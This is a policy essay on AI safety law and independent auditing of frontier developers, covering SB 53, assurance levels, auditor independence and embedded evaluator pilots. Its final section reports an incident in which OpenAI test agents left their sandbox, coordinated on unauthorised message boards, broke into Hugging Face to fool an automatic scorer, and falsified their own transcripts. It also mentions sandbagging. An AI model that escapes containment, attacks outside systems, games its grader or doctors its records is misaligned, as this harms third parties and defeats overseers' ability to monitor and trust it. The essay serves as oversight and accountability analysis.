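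The ambiguity could also protect OpenAI in a second way. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If OpenAI's reading of its framework was wrong but reasonable, its statement that it had activated "the associated safeguards" would probably be exempt.

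Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release. His view seems stronger, since a company that has to explain after the fact which models a safeguard covers has at least drafted its promise badly, though it hasn't necessarily broken it. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't appear to have brought a case over the release.

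xAI's numerical limit on lying would have given a prosecutor an easier start, but even then the company argued about whether the limit covered coding models. A number removes the argument about how much is too much, but a framework also has to say which models it applies to, who measures them and when.

A similar argument followed the Hugging Face break-in. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved looked "awfully like" one that met OpenAI's highest cyber tier, and the head of the Midas Project agreed. At that tier, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development can continue. But the tier refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and a company could argue for months over whether a few successful attacks count as "many" and whether the targets were critical or well defended.

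### What the authorities can verify

Singer and colleagues say that the Californian approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim about risks and safeguards. This seems to overstate what SB 53 does on its own. Working from documents, an official can check that a company has a framework covering the ten matters, published a report with each new model, and explained its changes and redactions on time. The official can also compare the company's incident reports with those from the public.

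The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect a company, test a model or see the data behind a summary. If a developer reports little risk, the office can't tell whether the assessment was thorough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

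The attorney general has stronger tools, but they come from his general powers. In late September 2026, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of his inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). With a subpoena, he can obtain test results and internal messages that no published framework contains. But a subpoena usually comes after something has gone wrong, and he needs a reason to suspect the company before issuing one.

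The lawsuit that followed in November also rested at least partly on older law. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. These let the state ask a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

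The European Commission has more direct powers under the AI Act. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are much closer to those the FAA had over Boeing, and they carry the same risk that an agency with too few specialists will end up relying on the company.

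Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also list basic matters the state has yet to settle, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that few people have the relevant expertise and that California may struggle to hire verifiers with no ties to the industry, though the moves don't make the analysis wrong.

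### Do these laws reward vague promises?

Making published promises binding does little to constrain a developer that promises little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53's minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The bill likewise sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

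Anthropic's two frameworks are the best evidence for the objection. Only the less detailed one is binding, so the law does little to enforce the promises that outsiders care about most. For example, Anthropic's weapons filters were off for contractors for 11 months. Anthropic had promised such filters in its voluntary policy, but the binding document required no particular safeguards, so the lapse may not have violated it. Anthropic's assurances during those months were probably sincere, in which case the good-faith exemption might cover them too.

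The fine is probably too small to explain why a company would write a thin document. Gallagher reports that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion, about 730,000 times a $1 million fine. A company may worry more about being sued at all, because a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal records. It may also want to stay free to change course.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks the lack of prescription is arguably a strength, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't accept that companies must therefore write their own. Her model is American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal agency writes rules that companies have to follow. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which governments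 choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods.

AI is harder to standardize than accounting. Accountants broadly agree on what a debt is, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's autonomy, as the Codex dispute showed. A standards body could start with less ambitious rules that require companies to state, for every threshold, which models it covers, which test determines whether a model has crossed it, and what happens if the test is inconclusive. These rules wouldn't strengthen a weak promise, but they would make it harder for a company to claim after a release that its promise was ambiguous. New York's new office could probably require much of this under its existing powers.

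### Burden without safety?

Other critics think the laws take developers' time and money without making anyone much safer. These two objections are in tension, because SB 53 keeps the burden low by mostly requiring large developers to do what the leading ones already did, which also limits the benefit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern across the American states, where stricter bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

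California's law alone is probably a small burden on companies. A company below the revenue threshold has to publish little more than its contact details and a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The burden could grow if many states passed versions with different forms and deadlines, but New York's amendments reduced that problem. In the EU and Britain, companies have sometimes delayed new models or not released them at all, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026). These delays hurt users, but safety duties can't be the whole explanation, because the AI Act doesn't apply in Britain.

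Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure works only when combined with enforcement and performance standards. It points out that financial disclosure didn't prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels haven't ended obesity. These examples prove less than they seem to, because a label can improve some people's diets without ending obesity, and the fair comparison is with a world that has no labels. The general point is still sound, and SB 53 is weak on both enforcement and performance standards.

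The more the law deters false claims, the more it helps outsiders. In one of the earlier invented examples, a strong enough threat of prosecution made a developer's claim about as informative as a clean audit. SB 53 probably has a much smaller effect, since it caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and deterring a bluff in another of those examples took a penalty of more than $500 million. SB 53 also doesn't punish honest mistakes, and many false assurances are likely to be honest mistakes by people who didn't test hard enough.

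AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive as long as legislators treat transparency as a start. The law prevents a large developer from quietly withdrawing its framework, and it lets an attorney general take action against a company that plainly ignores a clear promise. It will probably help most at companies that had published little before, and least at those whose practices it copied.

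### Federal proposals

Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict, so SB 53's future depends partly on federal policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. The September 2026 accord calls for some of those checks, but it is voluntary. If Congress followed the White House's recommendation, New York could lose its power to demand more detail from developers before ever using it.

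## Independent audits of AI developers

California can fine a developer for misleading the public about its safety work, but SB 53 does not give the state the right to inspect the developer, which an independent auditor can do. Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous checking by an outside body with deep access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether the company's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. By this definition, a researcher who tests a public chatbot isn't auditing it, because the researcher lacks that access.

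### Why publishing more isn't enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't justify trust in a frontier developer. Some important details must stay confidential, others need an expert to interpret them, and outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own work.

Confidentiality seems to be the strongest reason for an independent audit, because it would apply even to a perfectly honest company. Distrust of the company is a weaker reason for an audit in particular, since large enough penalties for false statements might also address it.

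An audit asks the public to trust the auditor instead of the company, though the public can't see all of the auditor's evidence either. This is an improvement only if the auditor has less reason than the company to distort the truth. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board created after the Enron scandal to supervise the accountants of American public companies. The body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

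They would leave most of the auditing to private organisations. They argue that government agencies struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that a government that already regulates AI would gain a great deal of power if it also did all the auditing.

### An audit from start to finish

An audit begins with a contract that specifies which claims the auditor will check, on which systems and against what standard. A company can undermine the audit at this stage by offering its safest product for inspection. Frontier developers have many versions of their models, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public ones. If an auditor had tested Anthropic's weapons filters on its public chatbot in late 2025, the filters would probably have worked, and the auditor would have missed the contractor platforms where they were off.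 Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a correct finding about one part that misleads people about the whole. They want auditors to assess the company as a whole and to be free to widen the scope when they find something worrying.

The auditor then needs access, which at its shallowest means sending the model questions over the internet, much as a customer would. Deeper access can include versions of the model without safeguards, its internal workings, training records, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. If the company selects the documents, the auditor may see only the flattering ones, so it should ask for random samples of logs and compare internal papers with public statements. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors can. Milgrom's suspicious buyer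 treats a salesman's silence in much the same way, but the auditor knows exactly which of its requests the company refused.

Auditors usually repeat the company's own evaluations to see whether the results hold, run private tests, and try to break the safeguards. The results can mislead if the model saw the questions in training, if it deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities (which researchers call sandbagging), or if the tested version differs from the one customers use. Auditors can partly address these problems by writing down in advance which results would count as a failure, hiding distinctive text in their questions to detect later whether a company trained a model on them, and comparing statistical signatures of the tested and released models.

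Before the auditor settles its findings, the company reads a draft and can correct factual errors. But the company can also use this review to bargain over the wording. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record the company's objections, print them in the final report where appropriate, and send disputes that remain unresolved to arbitration. Companies may also fix a problem before publication, which is good for safety but means that a company with a clean report may have had a serious problem a month earlier.

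An audit's conclusion should state the scope, the auditor's reservations and how much confidence the evidence supports. Accountants have struggled for decades with an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud but auditors promise much less. AI audits will probably have the same problem. An auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, and the developer's press office could shorten this to "independently tested and safe".

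Executives and the board normally receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A company with a contractual right to redact the auditor's report can use it to protect real secrets or to hide embarrassing findings. It therefore matters a great deal whether the contract lets the auditor tell readers that something is missing and how the gap affects its conclusions.

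A published audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should name the model version and safeguards it depends on, and lapse when either changes materially. An auditor might examine a company's governance once a year, review training runs and incidents as they happen, and monitor the public service continuously with automated checks. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should invalidate a finding. Too low a threshold would void the audit after every small update, while too high a threshold would let a company keep advertising a certificate after replacing the product it covered.

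### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels run from heavy reliance on the company's word to almost none. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it still takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model and what other systems it has | $300,000 to $600,000 |
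| 2: moderate | Spends months on one or more systems, repeats some of the company's tests, reads decision records and interviews staff across departments | That its samples are typical and that nobody is deliberately deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Works there for years with full access to the models and continuous monitoring of training and computing power | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly several million dollars a year |
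| 4: very high | Verifies hardware and records continuously, using several independent teams and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Possibly several million dollars a year |

The paper, published in January 2026, describes level 1 as the peak of current practice. At the time, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the few with more access usually examined one model at one point in time. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. For that review, METR (2025) saw unredacted internal materials, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. METR had earlier been wary of the word "audit", writing in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

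Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies because it can catch carelessness, selective reporting and gaps between written policy and practice. Compared with level 1, it mostly needs more time and access, along with agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues thought it could be ready by mid-2026. A level 2 auditor at Boeing might well have found the test pilot's ten-second reaction to MCAS, but only by sampling one of the documents that recorded it or interviewing someone who knew about it.

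A company determined to deceive could still pass a level 2 audit, for example by training a model in secret. To rule this out, a level 3 audit would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, and the methods for producing one are immature. Level 4 would also need tamper-evident records and checks on the chips, so that even a government that expected a rival to cheat could rely on the result. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have tried a secure system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that weren't in production. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

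Cost is probably not what stops leading developers from buying better audits, because even several million dollars a year is a tiny fraction of their revenue.

### When the audited company pays

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire someone else next time, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounting frauds their auditors failed to stop, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accountancy rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

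Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when this arrangement changes. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The system already had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed government certification, renewed every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. No auditor could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

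The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For each of the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants that chose their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than the measurements cost. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the assigned auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers'.

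Audits under the old system were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Out of 100 plants, then, 41 were clean and 59 dirty, and the auditors passed 93. Even if they passed all 41 clean plants, they must also have passed 52 dirty ones. A clean plant was therefore at most about 1.13 times as likely to pass as a dirty one, which makes a pass about as weak as the developer's unsupported word in the first Bayesian example.

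Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. This suggests that false reports fell because the incentives changed, not simply because more honest auditors joined the scheme.

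Pollution fell as well, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% drop. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors randomly across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the assignments.

### What Gujarat can teach AI auditors

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. They also tested all the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

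Auditing AI differs from auditing pollution in Gujarat in some large ways. A pollution reading has a right answer that a second team with the same equipment can check ten days later, but experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while there are only a handful of AI evaluators. Assigning them at random would achieve less, and could send an expert on model deception to examine a company's biological safeguards. The experiment does not show that AI evaluators are dishonest. Many have public reputations to protect, and they may care more about the truth than about winning the next contract.

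Paying auditors centrally and rechecking their work look easier to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that a separate body controls, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the same model. But auditors would also need guaranteed access, or developers could shut out the strict ones.

The plants probably reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them. An honest audit of an AI developer may change much less if nobody can act on a bad result.

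### Who reviews whom in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has probably reviewed more developers' internal evidence than any other outside body. When it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR said its published review contained no specific redactions requested by Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic cooperated with a separate METR study of risks from models inside AI companies.

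Even government testers can lose their access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing before release would continue after what Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, calls a White House hold. This suggests that voluntary access can depend on a foreign government as well as on the company.

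That September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Evaluators mostly welcomed the offers but wanted details, ideally in law. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes what they hoped to learn. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wanted to check whether a model had ever tried to undermine its own safety training. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI suggested comparing copies of a model saved during training to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

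A letter supported by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set out conditions for this kind of access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 22 September, OpenAI said outsiders could assess its models during training, but it named no partners and gave no terms, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026).

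The companies were less generous in private negotiations than in their public promises. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Another person, who knew of past dealings with developers, said the information a company wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

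Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators sensibly include holding no equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

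OpenAI's four pilots followed in November, and each covers a fairly narrow question.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
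| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce and Apollo Research describe their arrangements with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), respectively. Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, and it regards this right as essential. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

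Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could weaken one of the main benefits of being on site, because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which would be informative even though readers wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

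Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices and is glad the pilots are happening, but he argues they fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, by 4 December Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and outside researchers warned that it might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

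Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, as Mowshowitz says. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but an auditor is in an awkward position when its client might buy it.

The September promises have still given assessors access to source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Few outsiders had seen any of these a year earlier. Parts of this work resemble a level 2 audit in depth, but their scope is narrower because each team sees only what it agreed on with the company, and nobody has the job of judging OpenAI as a whole.

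### New laws on auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the registry is due in 2029.

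Using a verifier under the SB 813 framework is voluntary, according to a release from the California State Senate. The law may still help customers, insurers and courts distinguish rigorous auditors from consultants who favor the developer. Illinois has gone further with a law, signed by its governor in July 2026, that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a similar duty nationwide. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the verifiers. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, and state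 attorneys general could opt in to enforce the law. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An auditor's warning would then reach someone who could act on it, as in Gujarat. But the bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, where it was sent on 23 July.

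A licence or a place on a register shows that an auditor has met certain standards, but certifying auditors in Gujarat did not ensure honest audits. Legislators should probably care as much about who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether anyone rechecks its work, as about certification.

### Secrets, weak tests and too few auditors

Developers' fears about secrecy have some basis. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held copies of unreleased models would be a more tempting target. Companies considering a merger have a similar problem and often solve it with "clean rooms", where a few people can study confidential records without taking them away. OpenAI's pilots use a secure on-site environment for much the same purpose.

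Some precautions would damage the audit. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test unobserved by the company, because a company that sees an auditor's methods can prepare its next model for them. It seems better to control what evaluators can take out of the building than to watch what they look at.

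The weakness of AI testing is a more serious objection. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and even a developer with full access may not know what its model can do, a point made in the title of a 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An auditor can't certify that a frontier model is safe if nobody knows how to establish that. But an auditor can answer many useful questions without a mature science of testing, such as whether a company ran the tests it described on the model it released, whether its filters were on, and whether managers overruled their safety staff. Bad findings on such questions would matter however uncertain the rest of the field is.

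There are also too few people who can audit AI developers. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and Apollo's whole team at OpenAI is six people. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the FRONTIER Act would attract former AI engineers, insurance specialists and others by creating a market for licensed verifiers. Money seems to be available, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But if the law required audits, demand could grow faster than expertise, and weak auditors might end up doing the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for particular subjects and take responsibility for the whole audit.

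One precaution that Reuters describes would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators, because those at one developer would be unavailable to the others. Evaluators would also lose the chance to compare companies and notice when one is doing much worse than the rest. The ban would do less harm if it applied to individuals and not to whole organisations such as METR, which is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

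Rules that differ from place to place could waste much of auditors' scarce expertise. A developer may soon face a voluntary scheme in California, a compulsory audit in Illinois, the European Commission's experts and the auditor that the White House accord calls for. Some variety is useful while nobody knows which methods work best, but the basic terms of an audit shouldn't have to vary. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has already published a standard under which payment can't depend on the results and auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. If states and Congress adopted common terms on access, payment and publication, one thorough audit could satisfy several authorities, and a company couldn't choose the regime that lets it hide the most.

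## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI published an account of the incident and let three outside researchers examine part of the evidence. The public can rarely compare a developer's account of a serious failure with one by independent researchers who have seen the records, so this case is a good test of how much outside review adds.

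### The order of disclosure

Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in to the public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face.

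OpenAI (2026) published its first notice quickly, on 21 July, but this is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. When OpenAI's staff called Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

The notice described its findings as preliminary, and parts of it needed correcting or filling in. It attributed the incident to two models, one of them a "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI explained that this was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. The notice also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover what the agents were doing inside OpenAI on 19 July, but OpenAI had missed their last significant attack on Hugging Face six days earlier. The notice didn't mention that the agents had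 been communicating with each other, which turned out to be central to the incident.

Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were publicly demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published a detailed account first. Its report was 23 pages long, and OpenAI's update alongside it consisted of seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that agents had been leaving messages for each other on unauthorised message boards since May.

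OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published theirs. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's is 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The investigators' terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

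OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators could not check the first claim because that was also out of scope. Nearly all their evidence came from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators found that many of the test's tasks were probably impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. This finding is useful, but it also shifts some attention from OpenAI to the outside researchers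 who wrote the test.

The agreement excluded questions about the company's conduct, such as whether its safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated and whether its planned fixes would work. It also excluded three questions about the models, all of which METR had earlier recommended asking after such incidents: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

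METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't experiment on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". One noted redaction concerns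 how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

Although the two reports appeared on the same day, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming it was not part of their task. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, and both reports relied on OpenAI's records, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be.

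### How the investigators tested their own evidence

The original plan was a single two-day visit. On that visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI staff had selected the transcripts. The investigators proposed a broader collection, but OpenAI said the rest would take substantial time to assemble and preferred to go ahead with the existing one. METR agreed on condition that the report describe the gaps.

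On their second visit, the investigators measured the gaps in the transcripts. They had a nearly complete copy of the agents' main message board, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts captured roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

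OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had chosen the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test and found the exact origin of 93 of 100 messages, and the likely author of nearly all the others.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the extra data, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, and this became one of the report's three main conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying data that made the report more damaging to its models. But the episode also shows how misleading a company's selection of data can be, even if nobody intends to deceive. Without the message board, an investigator would have had no simple way to measure what was missing.

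The test compared one set of OpenAI's records with another, so it couldn't rule out gaps that affected both. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough access to alter it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered it in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

### What each report adds

| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | May to late July | 7 to 13 July |
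| How the agents cooperated and reasoned | In outline | In detail, with counts |
| How training contributed | OpenAI's own explanation | Out of scope |
| Warnings before the attack | Yes | Mostly out of scope |
| Activity inside OpenAI after 13 July | Yes | Out of scope |
| Safeguards and planned fixes | Yes | Out of scope |

The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to.

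The investigators also found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers before they attacked, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Storing the answers more securely would therefore not have removed the motive. OpenAI's first notice had said that the models wanted to obtain the test's solutions, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on the same day as the two reports, acknowledges that many agents already had the correct answer.

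Only OpenAI's report covers the warnings that its staff had received. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using a message board during a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

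According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. As at Boeing, some employees had information that the people making the decisions lacked. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

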